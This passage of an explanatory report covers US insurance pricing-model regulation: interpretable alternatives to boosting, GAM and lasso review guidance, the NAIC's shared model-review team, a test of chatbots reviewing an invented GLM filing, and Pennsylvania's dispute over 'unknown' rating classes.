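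The best model was an explainable boosting machine. It boosts one characteristic at a time and then adds a few selected pairs, so a modeler can write every effect in a lookup table. It beat the ordinary GBM on four of the five datasets (last column of the table above), though sometimes by very little. At least on these data, insurers could get the accuracy of boosting from a readable model.

### What insurers use

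NAIC surveys don't show how many car and home insurers price with each type of model. According to the NAIC's *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (2025), the health survey deliberately counted GLMs and smoothed regressions as AI, but the car and home surveys did not. A car insurer that prices entirely with GLMs could therefore truthfully report no AI in its pricing, while a high figure for AI use in the health survey may mean only that insurers use GLMs.

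Other evidence is anecdotal. In *Prize-Winning Paper Tackles Machine Learning Actuarial Models*, Henckaerts says that Marie-Pier Côté, one of the researchers behind the five-dataset comparison, has seen many Canadian insurers prefer gradient boosting for predicting claims. But an insurer may use a model internally to predict claims without filing it. Xu (2022), in *Approaches to Better Utilising Machine Learning Models for Efficient Modelling and Pricing*, a paper for Australian actuaries, says insurers often treat an unrestricted machine learning model as the "source of truth" about expected costs. They may be unable to use it directly because their premium software can't run it or because they couldn't explain the resulting prices. Some build a GLM on top of it, and others adjust their existing tables by hand.

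A GBM can therefore influence prices without appearing in the rating plan. Counting the models in filings would miss this.

### Using a GBM to build a simpler model

The least intrusive way to use a GBM is to identify interactions with it. *Boosting insights in insurance tariff plans with tree-based machine learning methods* (Henckaerts, Côté, Antonio and colleagues, 2019) found that a GBM consistently outperformed a GLM, single trees and random forests on a real insurance portfolio. The paper proposed using the GBM to find the important variables and interactions, which the insurer could then put into a GLM.

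Kloese's small tree for prior claims and age shows how this works. A GLM with a single interaction term can reproduce all four of its predictions:

- base amount (20 or older, no prior claim): $6
- under 20: $14 / $6 = 2.33
- prior claim: $16 / $6 = 2.67
- both: $20 / ($6 × 2.33 × 2.67) = 0.54

If the GLM dropped the last factor but kept the other two, it would predict about $37 for a young driver with a claim. A reviewer can see the correction and ask for the data behind it. A GLM with hundreds of interactions would also be unreadable, so the method works only if a few interactions account for most of the gain.

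The insurer can also approximate the whole GBM with a table. Henckaerts, Antonio and Côté (2020) automated this in *When stakes are high* and tested it on six insurance datasets. Their procedure uses partial dependence to estimate each characteristic's effect, groups values with similar effects, drops characteristics that matter little, and fits a GLM to the groups. A driver's age might become five bands with one relativity each. Krúpová and colleagues adapted the procedure to build their baseline GLM from an explainable boosting machine without pairwise interactions. The resulting table's deviance on test data was only 0.1 percent higher than the boosted model's.

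This doesn't require a GBM. Holvoet, Antonio and Henckaerts (2023) built the GLM in *Neural networks for insurance pricing with frequency and severity data* by first fitting a smoothed regression, then using a tree to divide its curves into bands.

Xu skipped the GLM and read the relativities directly off the GBM's partial dependence plots. On about 678,000 French policies, this kept part of the GBM's advantage. Xu also trained a smoothed regression to approximate the GBM's predictions. The two approaches produced prices within 10 percent of each other for 53 percent of policies and within 30 percent for 94 percent. For the remaining 6 percent, an insurer's choice between the two approaches would change the price by 30 percent or more.

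For this reason, a reviewer should ask for test results from the table that the insurer will use. The GBM's lift chart describes a different set of prices. The p-values of a regression trained on another model's predictions don't help either, because those predictions lack the random variation of real claims and so make the regression's estimates look far more certain than they are.

A GLM can also be unreadable. Blier-Wong and Kusmenko wrote a short description of each policyholder, used a large language model to convert it into a long list of numbers, compressed the list, and fitted a GLM to the result. This predicted claims better than an ordinary GLM, especially with few policies to learn from. But each coefficient applies to a blend of hundreds of numbers rather than to the driver's age or the car's power. The output also changed whenever they added a field outside the template, even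 an irrelevant one, so an insurer would have to control the wording of every description.

### Generalized additive models

The smoothed regression in these comparisons is close to a model that insurers can file under guidance of its own. CASTF adopted an appendix on generalized additive models (GAMs) in the spring of 2023, according to Kloese and colleagues. A GAM is a GLM in which some characteristics have a curve in place of a coefficient:

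g(μ) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + f₁(x₂) + …

Here μ is the expected cost, g is the link function, the β terms work as they do in a GLM, and each f is a smooth curve. The software builds each curve by adding up simple shapes called basis functions. With a log link, a reviewer can convert the curve's height at any point into a relativity. If the curve for age has a height of 0.40 at age 20, a 20-year-old's relativity is e^0.40, or about 1.49.

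A flexible enough curve could pass through every bump in the data, so the software subtracts a penalty for "wiggliness". For one curve, it maximizes

log-likelihood − λ ∫ f″(x)² dx

The log-likelihood measures how well the model fits the data. The integral is large if the curve bends sharply and zero if it is a straight line. The smoothing parameter λ sets the exchange rate between the two. Suppose the software is choosing between these two curves:

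| Age | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.10 | −0.05 |
| Wiggly | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 | −0.05 |

The straight line falls by 0.15 at every step, so its penalty is zero. The wiggly curve falls by 0.30, rises by 0.20 and falls by 0.35, so its slope changes by 0.50 and then by −0.55. The squares of these changes add up to about 0.55, a rough approximation of the integral. If the wiggly curve improves the log-likelihood by 3, it scores better than the straight line when λ is 1, because its penalty is only 0.55. When λ is 10, the penalty is 5.5 and the straight line scores better.

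Kloese and colleagues advise reviewers to concentrate on the shape of the finished curve, which is a Level 1 item. The basis functions are at Level 4, since different choices may produce much the same curve. They suggest several checks:

- Does the shape match the insurer's rational explanation?
- Is the confidence band very wide, or could a horizontal line fit inside it? If so, the data are consistent with no effect at all.
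- Does the curve look too noisy, or too smooth?
- What happens at the far left and right, and wherever there are few customers? A curve can keep climbing past the last reliable data point.

The R package mgcv also reports approximate p-values for the curves. These tend to be too low because they ignore the uncertainty in the smoothing parameter λ, so a reviewer may want a stricter threshold than 0.05. Concurvity measures how closely the other terms in the model could reproduce a curve. The NAIC staff's rule of thumb is that a worst-case value above 0.8 is too high.

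Smoothing can also hide real jumps. In Xu's French data, brand-new cars had far more claims than one-year-old cars. The GBM captured this drop, but the GAMs smoothed it away, so premiums based on them would have been too low for new cars. A plot of predicted against actual claims by vehicle age would reveal the error, and the modeler could fix it by giving new cars their own category.

### Lasso, ridge and elastic net

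Penalized regressions deal with a different weakness of GLMs, which is that they take a coefficient at face value even when few customers support it. These models have the same form as a GLM but choose coefficients that minimize

−log-likelihood + λ × penalty

The penalty depends on the method:

- *Lasso* uses the sum of the absolute coefficients, Σ|β|.
- *Ridge* uses the sum of their squares, Σβ².
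- *Elastic net* mixes the two, α Σ|β| + (1 − α) Σβ², with α between 0 and 1.

All three pull the coefficients toward zero, and therefore the relativities toward 1.00. If λ is zero, the result is an ordinary GLM. For the two coefficients in the earlier example, we can keep the arithmetic simple by assuming that moving a coefficient from its GLM value b to β worsens the fit by ½(β − b)². The lasso then moves each coefficient toward zero by λ, stopping at zero, and ridge divides each one by 1 + 2λ.

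| | Recent claim | Low mileage |
|---|---|---|
| GLM | 0.336 (relativity 1.40) | −0.105 (0.90) |
| Lasso, λ = 0.12 | 0.216 (1.24) | 0 (1.00) |
| Ridge, λ = 0.25 | 0.224 (1.25) | −0.070 (0.93) |

Modelers use the lasso to select variables because it can remove them altogether, as it did with the mileage discount. Ridge shrinks the discount but keeps it. In a real model, the penalty has less effect where there are many customers, so it mostly changes relativities supported by little data.

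When zero isn't a sensible value to pull a coefficient toward, an insurer can use a variant called lasso credibility to pull it toward another value, such as the relativity the state has already approved. If the approved mileage relativity were 0.95, the lasso in this example would leave it at 0.95, because the new data are not strong enough to justify a change. The NAIC's *Appendix B-RGLM* (2024), the guidance for this family of models, tells reviewers to check that the chosen starting point is reasonable, since it does not come from the latest data. Another variant, the derivative lasso, automatically sets the bands for an ordered characteristic such as age. Reviewers may want to check that it has merged enough neighboring values to remove implausible reversals, such as a relativity that dips at age 43 and rises again at 44.

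A draft of the appendix drew three comment letters in September 2024, and NAIC staff brought a revised version to CASTF for adoption that November. Much of the appendix repeats the GLM list, because these models still produce a table of relativities. For instance, a rational explanation for each variable stays at Level 3. The main additions concern the penalty. At Level 1, the insurer should say why it prefers a penalized model to an ordinary GLM, and at Level 2 it should give the value of λ and explain how it chose that value. Picking the λ that gives the lowest deviance or highest Gini index on test data is usually acceptable. At Level 4, a reviewer with serious concerns can ask how the coefficients would change with a higher or lower λ.

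### Substitutes for p-values

Many packages for fitting these models, including the widely used glmnet, report no p-values. The omission is deliberate. An ordinary p-value depends on the standard error, which covers only the variation from one sample to another. The penalty adds a second kind of error, bias, because it pulls every estimate toward zero:

mean squared error = variance + bias²

Suppose the true coefficient is 0.336, but a heavy penalty keeps the estimate close to 0.05, with a standard error of 0.01. The usual confidence interval would run from 0.03 to 0.07, which is narrow but far from the true value. Kloese and colleagues quote a warning that standard errors "are not very meaningful for strongly biased estimates".

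The appendix therefore asks at Level 1 for other evidence that each variable's effect is stable. The insurer can supply any of three kinds.

The first is a *bootstrap*. The modeler refits the model at least 100 times, each time on a random sample as large as the original dataset, in which the same record can appear more than once. The modeler then plots the average factor for each variable with its 5th and 95th percentiles. Kloese and colleagues did this with 1,000 samples for an elastic net. A narrow range suggests a stable effect. If the range includes both positive and negative coefficients, the data don't show whether the characteristic should carry a surcharge or a discount. The computing time may be impractical for a large dataset.

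*Comparing folds* takes less work. Many insurers choose λ by cross-validation, in which they divide the data into, say, five parts and fit the model five times, leaving out a different part each time. A reviewer can compare the five resulting sets of coefficients. Insurers often send only the final model's coefficients, and the modeler may have to tell the software to save the others. The comparison is less informative with more than 20 folds because the models share nearly all their data. Any two models have 75 percent of their training records in common with five folds and about 95 percent with 20.

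The third option is a *reference GLM*, an ordinary GLM with the same variables, whose p-values serve as an approximation. These p-values may be a little too low, and they aren't much use if the two models' coefficients are very different. The NAIC staff would also like to know why an insurer that has built a reference GLM doesn't file that model instead. The insurer could use the lasso to choose the variables and then fit an ordinary GLM to them.

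The guidance doesn't spell out that bootstraps and folds measure how much a coefficient varies but cannot detect bias, so a heavier penalty makes almost any model look more stable. In the example above, a bootstrap would give a narrow range around 0.05 and seem reassuring. A reviewer should look at λ alongside the bootstrap and check whether predicted costs match actual costs for each group of customers.

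### What the random columns prove

In the NAIC staff's experiment, seven of 100 random columns passed the 0.05 significance threshold, and the lift chart still looked acceptable with two of them in the model. If the columns are independent, seven or more would pass 23 percent of the time, so the result was not unusual.

The lift chart looked acceptable because errors from a meaningless variable cancel out in averages. Suppose a random column raises the price by 3 percent for half the customers and lowers it by 3 percent for the rest. Each tenth of the chart contains roughly equal numbers of both groups, so its average prediction hardly changes. But two customers with the same expected costs could pay prices about 6 percent apart, which is unfair discrimination under rating law.

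The experiment used one dataset and a GLM, but the cancellation doesn't depend on the type of model. It also applies to deviance and the Gini index, since both describe the whole portfolio. A GBM that reduces error by 4 percent may be a better model overall and still contain variables that don't belong in a rating plan. P-values don't solve the problem either, because both random columns were statistically significant.

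A plot of actual against predicted costs for the single variable on holdout data is much more likely to expose it. Customers with a 1 in the random column would cost about the same as customers with a 5, although the model had predicted a difference.

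## The NAIC's shared model reviewers and their test of chatbots

Many insurance departments had nobody who could interpret a bootstrap or a holdout plot if an insurer supplied one. In March 2018 Todd Kiser, Utah's insurance commissioner, said that some rate filings in his state might violate the law but that his staff lacked the expertise to understand the models behind them. He said Utah would have to charge insurers an extra assessment to develop its own experts if the NAIC could not supply some for the states to share, according to JD Supra's *NAIC Report 2018 Spring National Meeting* (2018). The NAIC set up a team, which now reviews models at the request of states. In 2026 two of its actuaries tested whether chatbots could do the same job.

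### From the first proposal to the manual

Regulators had been discussing the idea for at least a year. In March 2017 Charles Angell, chief actuary of Alabama's insurance department, told a meeting of actuaries about a possible consulting team that "would not be a regulator", as Insurance Journal (2017) reported. The team would advise a department on problems in how a model was built, and the state would decide whether the model complied with its law. Angell thought insurers would benefit too, because they could deal with technical objections in one place instead of in many states. *NAIC Big Data Working Group Update*, a note from the law firm Carlton Fields, describes an early proposal for a panel of five to ten state actuaries, which would also have drawn up a checklist of the data insurers had to file.

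Insurers worried that states would end up delegating their authority to the NAIC, which has no legal power over rates. But in April 2018 the NAIC's Executive Committee agreed to find out what skills and how many people the work would require. By the end of the year, staff had surveyed the states about these needs, and the NAIC's lawyers were asking states how they could share information about models without breaking their confidentiality laws, according to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *NAIC Report* (2018).

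Management recommended building the team gradually. In 2019 the NAIC used its existing staff to draft an agreement for states to sign, worked out a review procedure with a consulting actuary, and created a database of reviews that only regulators can open. At first the team took its guidance from the white paper. CASTF released a draft manual in June 2025 and accepted comments until July 25. A small group led by Tom Zuppan of Arizona then revised it, and CASTF adopted the manual on November 4, 2025, with one abstention and no votes against, according to NAIC minutes.

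### From the state's request to the report

A department has to sign the agreement before it can use the service. The NAIC charges nothing, and a department that signs doesn't have to request any reviews. Some sign as a precaution, in case their own modeling expert resigns. Once a department signs, NAIC staff get access to the state's filings in SERFF, where regulators can normally see only their own state's filings.

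A reviewer who receives an unfamiliar model first searches the database for an earlier review of it. If there isn't one, the reviewer asks the insurer for the documents on the NAIC's checklist and sends them to the team, with any special instructions. Within two business days, the team replies with a date by which it can finish. The state can accept the date or withdraw the request.

GLMs, tree-based models, penalized and smoothed regressions, and neural networks each have their own checklist. Each checklist separates the documents the team needs before it starts from those it may need if something about the model looks unusual. According to the draft manual, complete submissions will save one NAIC report per filing, which suggests that the team had been using whole reports to request missing documents.

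Many of the items come from the white paper. To show how a model will affect customers, the insurer provides histograms of premium changes, in steps of 5 percentage points, before and after any cap, and describes which customers face the largest increases and decreases. For a GLM, it highlights every proposed factor that differs from the indicated one by more than 10 percent. It must also state what the model optimizes and whether it considers anything other than differences in expected cost. Allstate would have had to mention its retention models to answer that question fully.

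The neural network checklist is mainly about models that classify images, such as aerial photographs of roofs. The insurer describes who labeled the training images and how often the labelers agreed, the season in which the photographs were taken, and how a homeowner can appeal. It also supplies a confusion matrix, a table that counts the model's correct and incorrect classifications. Here is an invented one for 1,000 roofs:

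| | Roof is in poor condition | Roof is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicts poor | 40 | 20 |
| Model predicts sound | 10 | 930 |

The model's accuracy is 97 percent, since it classifies 970 of the 1,000 roofs correctly. Its precision is only 67 percent, because 20 of the 60 roofs it classifies as poor are sound. The owners of those 20 roofs might pay a surcharge or lose their coverage. Its recall, the share of poor roofs that it finds, is 80 percent. The NAIC asks for all three figures, along with ten false positives and heat maps showing which parts of each image influenced the prediction. A reviewer could then notice, for instance, that the model had mistaken a tree's shadow for damage.

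### Objections, the follow-up call and the database

The team reports technical problems with the model to the state, not to the insurer, and the state decides what to send the insurer as objections. The team writes no objections itself and makes no recommendations, even on a single variable. It also does not separately analyze disparate impact or correlation with characteristics that the law forbids insurers to use. A model can therefore go through the whole review without anyone testing it for racial bias.

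When the insurer answers the objections, the state forwards the answers to the team, which aims to assess them within 30 days. If high- or medium-priority questions remain after this second assessment, the state arranges a call with the insurer to settle what its next submission must cover.

Insurers who feared a transfer of authority were partly right. The state makes the decision, but the team ranks the questions, and a department that asked for help because it could not judge the model cannot easily disagree. Washington's insurance department noticed a related ambiguity in the draft manual, whose stated purpose was to guide NAIC staff. In a comment reproduced in the NAIC's *2026 Proposed Charges* (2025), a packet of meeting papers, the department said the manual also seemed meant to guide regulators.

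The team adds each finished report to the database, where regulators from every participating state can read it. States can also upload their own reviews, and a monthly email lists the additions. One report can save many departments the same work, but if the team overlooks a fault, many departments may overlook it too. The team has also written comparison reports, which describe how an insurer's model in one state differs from a version already reviewed in another. Under the draft manual, the team writes these only if staff have time within 30 days of the request.

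Under the agreement, the report does not replace the department's own judgment, and the NAIC gives no warranty that it is correct. A department that wants to use a report in a hearing has to notify the NAIC and pay for any help it needs. If someone subpoenas confidential material from the NAIC, the NAIC has to tell the state and do its best to resist.

### How the NAIC rations reviews

In late 2026 the NAIC listed two actuaries for rate modeling, Roberto Perez and Sam Kloese. Two people cannot review every model that insurers file, so the June 2025 draft set these limits:

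- The team reviews models from the 20 largest insurance groups and from vendors licensed or operating in at least ten states. It can make exceptions for a new product or for an innovative model from a smaller company.
- No state can have more than two new models reviewed in a calendar month, and states that have made fewer requests in the past six months get priority.
- The team holds at least four places a month for states that must respond to a filing within a fixed time, often 30 days.
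- For each new model, it reserves two further places to assess the insurer's answers to objections.

If five states each sent two models a month, they would fill 30 places, ten for the first reviews and 20 for the answers. Perez and Kloese would each have to complete 15 assessments a month if they did all of this work. CASTF checks the queue every quarter. If the team can't keep up, CASTF looks for efficiencies or other resources before it discusses more NAIC staff.

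The reserved places may not be enough for a state with a short deadline. Pennsylvania, for example, has 30 days to refuse a home insurance filing, or 60 with an extension. If the team takes 20 days to write its first report, the insurer takes 15 days to answer the objections, and the team takes the full 30 days to assess the answers, the review will last 65 days, which is longer than even the extended deadline allows.

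NAMIC, the trade group that had fought the white paper's language on causation, wrote that its members generally found the team slower than the states' own reviewers. It expected the monthly limit to cause further delays. It gave no figures, so the size of the problem is unclear. NAMIC wanted departments to rebuild their own staffs, since the departments have the legal authority over rates. That would also ease the shortage, but Utah's commissioner had already said insurers would have to pay for it.

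The trade group APCIA objected to choosing insurers for review by size. It argued that large companies can often afford better modelers, while a small company with few resources may file a worse model and escape review. It suggested also considering how many complaints an insurer receives per policy, or having the lead regulator of each insurance group grade the group's management of model risk from A to C.

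APCIA is probably right that an insurer's size is a poor guide to how likely its model is to be faulty. But a fault in a large insurer's model affects more customers, and more states can use the NAIC's report on it. Combining size with a grade, as APCIA proposed, would account for both the likelihood of a fault and its reach. Under the draft rules, a small insurer's badly built but conventional GLM gets no NAIC review, and the state's own staff have to find the problems.

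### Secret reports and rigid checklists

Allstate's main complaint was that insurers have too little contact with the team. It asked for earlier discussions, notice when the team was reviewing one of its models, and a copy of the report. It also wanted to know which states had signed the agreement. Allstate said this information would help it improve later filings and respond faster to other states. The NAIC does not publish a list of the states that have signed, although a state may disclose that it has.

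Confidentiality makes it easier for reviewers to be candid and protects any trade secrets from the filing that appear in their reports. But an insurer already knows its own trade secrets, and if it can't see the report on its model, it can't point out mistakes before other states rely on the report. Allstate's request for a copy of the report on its own model is therefore stronger than its request for information about reviews of other insurers' models.

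NAMIC also asked for copies of the reports and a list of the participating states, with the law each state uses to share insurers' data. It had seen Maine's agreement and thought it was strong, mainly because of Maine's confidentiality statutes. It warned that the same agreement might protect insurers less well in a state with weaker laws.

The meeting papers include the revised checklists with the changes marked. None of those changes gives insurers access to the reports or replaces size as a test of which models to review. The trade groups did get several of the changes they wanted to the checklists themselves, which APCIA had complained were too detailed and allowed too little choice of method.

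| Complaint | Revised checklist |
|---|---|
| APCIA: p-values are not always meaningful | For a GLM, the insurer can use any of five methods to show that a variable is significant |
| APCIA: a lift chart does not always need 20 groups | The minimum is apparently 10 |
| APCIA: giving every modeler's credentials is a burden | Only the lead modeler and the reviewing actuary, and only sometimes |
| NAMIC: 100 sample records is too many | 10 records, and only sometimes |
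| NAMIC: it is unclear when a revised model counts as new | A model is a "refresh" if it keeps the same data sources, variables and modeling assumptions |
| NAMIC: rational explanations are subjective | No change, except for a reference to the white paper |

The five methods include p-values and several comparisons of the model with and without the variable. One of these uses the Akaike information criterion (AIC):

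AIC = 2 × (number of coefficients) − 2 × log-likelihood

A lower AIC is better. Adding a variable improves the log-likelihood at least slightly even if the variable is useless, so the first term raises the AIC for each extra coefficient. A variable with one coefficient lowers the AIC only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than 1.

On rational explanations, NAMIC repeated its argument about correlation and added that people can interpret the same explanation differently. One editor disagreed in the margin of the draft, noting that regulators wanted the explanations because of the white paper, and four others agreed. The team's next project produced an example that supported these editors.

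### An invented filing with 30 faults

Real filings contain trade secrets, so reviewers can't upload them to a public chatbot. For their test, Perez and Kloese (2026) made up a filing, which they described in *Can Gen AI Review a Pricing GLM?*, a presentation in CASTF's book club series. It was about 40 pages long, contained a single GLM for car insurance, and met most of the NAIC checklist's requirements. It also contained 30 faults, from typos to unjustifiable prices.

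They began with a million imaginary customers and 12 characteristics that really did affect costs, such as prior claims and vehicle type. Each customer's expected cost was $500 multiplied by the relativities they had assumed. They then drew an actual cost from a Tweedie distribution, which produces zero for most customers and a large amount for a few. The expected number of claims in this distribution is

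μ^(2 − p) / [φ × (2 − p)]

where μ is the expected cost, and p and φ control the shape and spread. Perez and Kloese set p to 1.5 and φ to 1,000. For a customer with an expected cost of $500, this gives √500 / 500, or about 0.045 claims. Roughly one such customer in 23 has a claim, and the average claim is about $11,200.

Next they added 100 columns of random noise, each 5 percent "yes" and 95 percent "no", and changed 30 percent of the entries to "missing". They kept the three columns with the lowest p-values and labeled them as recent purchases of a Fender guitar, access to a Casualty Actuarial Society seminar, and Coldplay concert tickets. The filing offered discounts for the first two and a surcharge for the third. Its rational explanation for the surcharge was that people who buy Coldplay tickets "often make poor decisions" and so have more accidents.

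The guitar column failed the statistical tests that Perez and Kloese ran, but the seminar and concert columns passed all three: p-values, AIC and an F-test, which compares the model's fit with and without the variable. Those two columns failed only because they lacked a good rational explanation. A plot of actual against predicted costs on test data would probably have exposed them too, but the filing included such plots only for the training data. Under NAMIC's position that correlation with losses is enough, a reviewer would have little reason to object to the Coldplay surcharge.

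The filing also applied the surcharge to every customer whose concert ticket purchases were unknown. About 3.5 percent of customers were recorded as having bought tickets and 30 percent had missing data, so about 90 percent of those paying the surcharge had no recorded purchase.

Other faults included these:

- The text gave the split between training and test data as 80/20, but a table showed 70/30.
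- The text named the gamma distribution where it should have named the Tweedie. A gamma distribution cannot produce a cost of zero, which is what most customers had.
- The text named an identity link, which adds effects together, although the insurer's factors multiply.
- The insurer did not disclose how many variables it had tried.
- The curve for driver age turned downward for the oldest drivers.
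- Proposed factors for some insurance scores were much higher than the indicated ones.
- The person certifying the model, Dug Waffles Kloese, was not an actuary but had spent over three years "working closely with" one. A poll question in the presentation suggests that Dug is a dog.

### What the language models found

Perez and Kloese gave the filing to four language models, with a list of questions based on the NAIC's GLM checklist. They told each model to act as an actuary with more than 20 years of experience, answer the questions in order, cite evidence from the filing, and point out gaps and inconsistencies. After scoring the answers, they added questions about the faults the models had missed, reworded others, and tried again.

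| Model | Faults found, first round | Faults found, second round |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 14 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 14 | 12 |
| Gemini, through Google's NotebookLM | 5 | 10 |
| GPT-5, then GPT-5.2 | 2 | 14 |

In the first round, none of the chatbots flagged Dug's qualifications, the conflicting data splits, the wrong distribution and link function, or the factors for missing data. When asked more specific questions, chatbots flagged the unqualified certifier, the poor explanations for the three random columns, and signs that some variables overlapped too much. More than one still missed the wrong distribution and link function, the use of training data for validation, and the conflicting splits, which a careful reader could find by comparing a sentence with a table.

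DeepSeek did worse with the more detailed questions. Its first review criticized the insurer for "pure p-value fishing" and listed every place where the selected factors departed from the indicated ones. Its second review left out the fishing and gave only an example of the departures. The specific questions may have narrowed its answers, but a drop of two faults could also be chance, since the same model can give different answers to the same prompt. The result is also relevant to human reviewers. Perez and Kloese concluded that no single list of questions could capture every possible problem, which supports APCIA's warning about relying too heavily on checklists.

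The second-round scores probably overstate how well these models would have done on an unfamiliar filing. Perez and Kloese wrote the new questions after seeing which faults the models had missed, then tested them on the same filing, which is like testing a GBM on its training data. GPT's improvement from 2 to 14 also reflects a newer version of the model as well as better questions.

Thirteen of the 30 faults concern the guitar, seminar and concert variables, so a chatbot could score well by flagging these as absurd, even with little ability to analyze GLMs. A typing error counts as much as a surcharge on a third of the customers. The scores leave out false alarms, which take up a reviewer's time, and the test did not compare the chatbots with human reviewers who had not seen the list of faults. One invented filing cannot settle how useful chatbots are for reviewing real ones, and OpenAI,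 Anthropic and Google have released stronger models since.

Perez and Kloese concluded that generative AI "probably shouldn't" review a pricing GLM, because it lacked common sense and experts still had to check its answers for errors. They answered "Absolutely!" to the question of whether it could assist a reviewer. Filings can run to thousands of pages, and a chatbot can summarize them, extract tables, write code and draw plots.

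They also asked the audience, before and after presenting the results, whether they would consider having AI check a GLM filing they were preparing. The share who thought it would not improve on their existing checks rose from 3 of 68 to 12 of 62. Most said they would consider it or had already done so (56 people before and 48 after).

The team already used Microsoft's Copilot, then running on GPT-5.2, to extract basic information when scheduling reviews, find references on modeling problems, and write code that plots indicated against selected factors. The NAIC's security settings prevented Copilot from opening documents labeled as more sensitive than public. Perez and Kloese suggested scoring new language models as they come out and training a confidential one on the team's reports.

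## Filings refused or changed: Pennsylvania's "unknown" customers

The filing that Perez and Kloese invented charged customers extra when the insurer didn't know whether they had bought concert tickets. Real filings often penalize missing information too, according to Michael McKenney, who directs the review of property and casualty rates at Pennsylvania's insurance department. In 2025 he asked CASTF to agree on limits. He also described a filing that his department would not approve until the insurer removed one factor.

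### How customers become "unknown"

Insurers used to ask applicants how long they had owned their car or how many bathrooms their house had. Many now buy the answers from data vendors, which saves the cost of asking and makes it harder for applicants to lie. If the vendor returns nothing, the insurer often puts the customer in a class labeled "unknown", which has its own relativity in the rating plan.

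The NAIC explained the problem to consumer representatives in a July 2025 letter. If a two-year-old roof has a relativity of 0.50 and a roof of unknown age has 1.00, a homeowner whose new roof is missing from the vendor's records pays twice as much as a neighbor whose identical roof is recorded. Someone with a 30-year-old roof missing from the records probably pays too little. Neither is likely to find out, because the characteristics in a rating plan are often confidential.

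A vendor may find no data on a customer because no record exists, or because someone misspelled a name or mistyped a character in a vehicle identification number. Risk and Regulatory Consulting, a firm that reviews filings for states, pointed to a newer cause. Some home insurers rate roofs from aerial photographs, which may not yet show a newly built house. The insurer then classes the roof as "unknown," even though a new roof usually lowers the price.

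### What Pennsylvania's reviewers found

McKenney told CASTF on November 4, 2025, that unknown classes appeared in countless Pennsylvania filings and affected every kind of rating variable, according to NAIC minutes. That morning, one of his actuaries had shown him a filing in which the insurer proposed to set prices using a consumer score that the vendor could not supply for 45 percent of the policies. Other insurers had assigned customers to the unknown class because the vendor's system was down when they queried it. McKenney said these insurers were claiming that "vendor system down" was a valid class of risk.

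The most extreme example concerned rating territory, which an insurer can work out from the customer's address. One insurer's rate for an unknown territory was more than 1,000 percent higher than its rate for a known one. The insurer removed the factor after the department raised the matter three times, and the department then approved the filing.

Less dramatic cases may matter more because they affect ordinary customers. In a letter to CASTF, McKenney reproduced a table of factors for length of car ownership. Someone who had owned a car for at least three years, but whose vendor record lacked this fact, would pay too much for every type of coverage:

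| Coverage | Overcharge |
|---|---|
| Injuries to other people | 13.8% |
| Damage to other people's property | 9.3% |
| Theft, weather and similar damage | 16.3% |
| Collision | 8.5% |

McKenney could not see why the insurer didn't put the question on its application. His reviewers had also seen "unknown" classes for the number of doors on a car and, in a filing still under review, for the customer's age.

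Gennady Stolyarov of Nevada had come across the problem years earlier in a credit-scoring plan. The factor was 0.95 for customers without a foreclosure, 1.10 for those with one, and 5.0 for those whose information was missing, according to NAIC minutes from August 2025. Stolyarov argued that a customer either has a foreclosure or doesn't. On that reasoning, the factor for missing information should fall between 0.95 and 1.10.

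McKenney and Stolyarov did not name any insurers, so nobody outside the departments can check their accounts or read the insurers' explanations. McKenney also did not say how many filings there were, so his examples show that some insurers proposed indefensible factors but not how common such factors are.

### Why a factor of 1.00 is often a surcharge

Insurers often give unknown customers a factor of 1.00 and call it neutral, since multiplying by 1.00 changes nothing. But adding a new characteristic to the plan also changes the base price.

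Suppose an insurer needs an average premium of $500 and charges everyone that amount. It then adds a characteristic whose relativities average 0.94, because most customers qualify for a discount. If it left the base price alone, the average premium would fall to $470. To keep collecting $500, it has to raise the base price:

$500 / 0.94 ≈ $532

A customer with a factor of 1.00 now pays $532, 6.4 percent more than before, although the insurer has learned nothing new about them. Pennsylvania therefore wanted insurers to give unknown customers the weighted average factor, which is 0.94 here and would keep their premium at $500 ($532 × 0.94).

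The calculation assumes that very few customers are unknown. If 45 percent are unknown and receive 1.00, the average relativity is 0.55 × 0.94 + 0.45 × 1.00, or 0.967, and the base price rises only to about $517. The average known customer then pays $486. Unknown customers still pay 6.4 percent more than known customers on average, because the ratio of 1.00 to 0.94 doesn't depend on their number.

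A factor of 1.00 can also be a discount, if the known relativities average more than 1.00. But when the characteristic offers only discounts, 1.00 is the highest price available. Roosevelt Mosley, a consulting actuary who spoke to CASTF at the request of the insurers' trade group APCIA, largely agreed. For a plan with factors of 0.97 and 1.00 and equal numbers of customers in each class, he said he would prefer to give unknown customers the average, 0.985, and that 1.00 was not neutral "if neutral means average".

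### Pennsylvania's proposal

In October 2025 McKenney proposed two thresholds. An insurer could not use a variable if its value would be unknown for more than 10 percent of customers, and could use it without further steps if the value would be unknown for fewer than 2.5 percent. Between those thresholds, the insurer would have to ask the customer for the missing information or disclose which characteristics it had rated as unknown. It could still issue the policy immediately and charge the unknown rate until the customer replied.

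The proposal also called for two lists. One would exempt variables for which missing information is informative, as when a credit bureau has no file on someone who doesn't borrow. The other would cover variables, such as territory, that could never have an unknown class. For variables on neither list, the insurer would use the weighted average factor and recalculate it every year.

McKenney based his argument on the equal-risk principle from the price optimization dispute. He added that ASOP 12, the actuarial standard on risk classification, describes characteristics as measurable or observable, but that an insurer has observed nothing about an unknown customer. In his view, the "unknown" class groups people with very different expected costs.

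In their request for comments, CASTF's leaders suggested that the principle had always been that customers with the same *identified* risks pay the same rate, since insurers have never known everything about any customer. Two people with identical roofs don't have the same identified risk if the insurer knows the age of only one roof. Read that way, the principle permits almost any unknown class, unless the insurer also has some duty to find the missing information.

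### Whether missing data predict losses

APCIA argued that insurers can treat "unknown" as a class like any other if its losses differ from the average. For example, vendors may lack details for older cars, and older cars may have different claims. The American Academy of Actuaries agreed that an unknown class is acceptable if it correlates with expected losses, and said an insurer does not have to establish why the data are missing.

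The statistical point is correct, but the reason still matters. Take 1,000 customers without a score, where the average known customer costs $500:

| Reason for the missing score | Customers | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| No credit history | 800 | $600 |
| Vendor's system was down | 200 | $500 |
| All unknown customers | 1,000 | $580 |

An insurer that looks only at the last row will find that missing scores predict higher losses and set a factor of 1.16. The factor is accurate for the class as a whole, but the 200 customers affected by the outage pay 16 percent too much. If the vendor reports why it returned no score, the insurer can separate the two groups or repeat the query.

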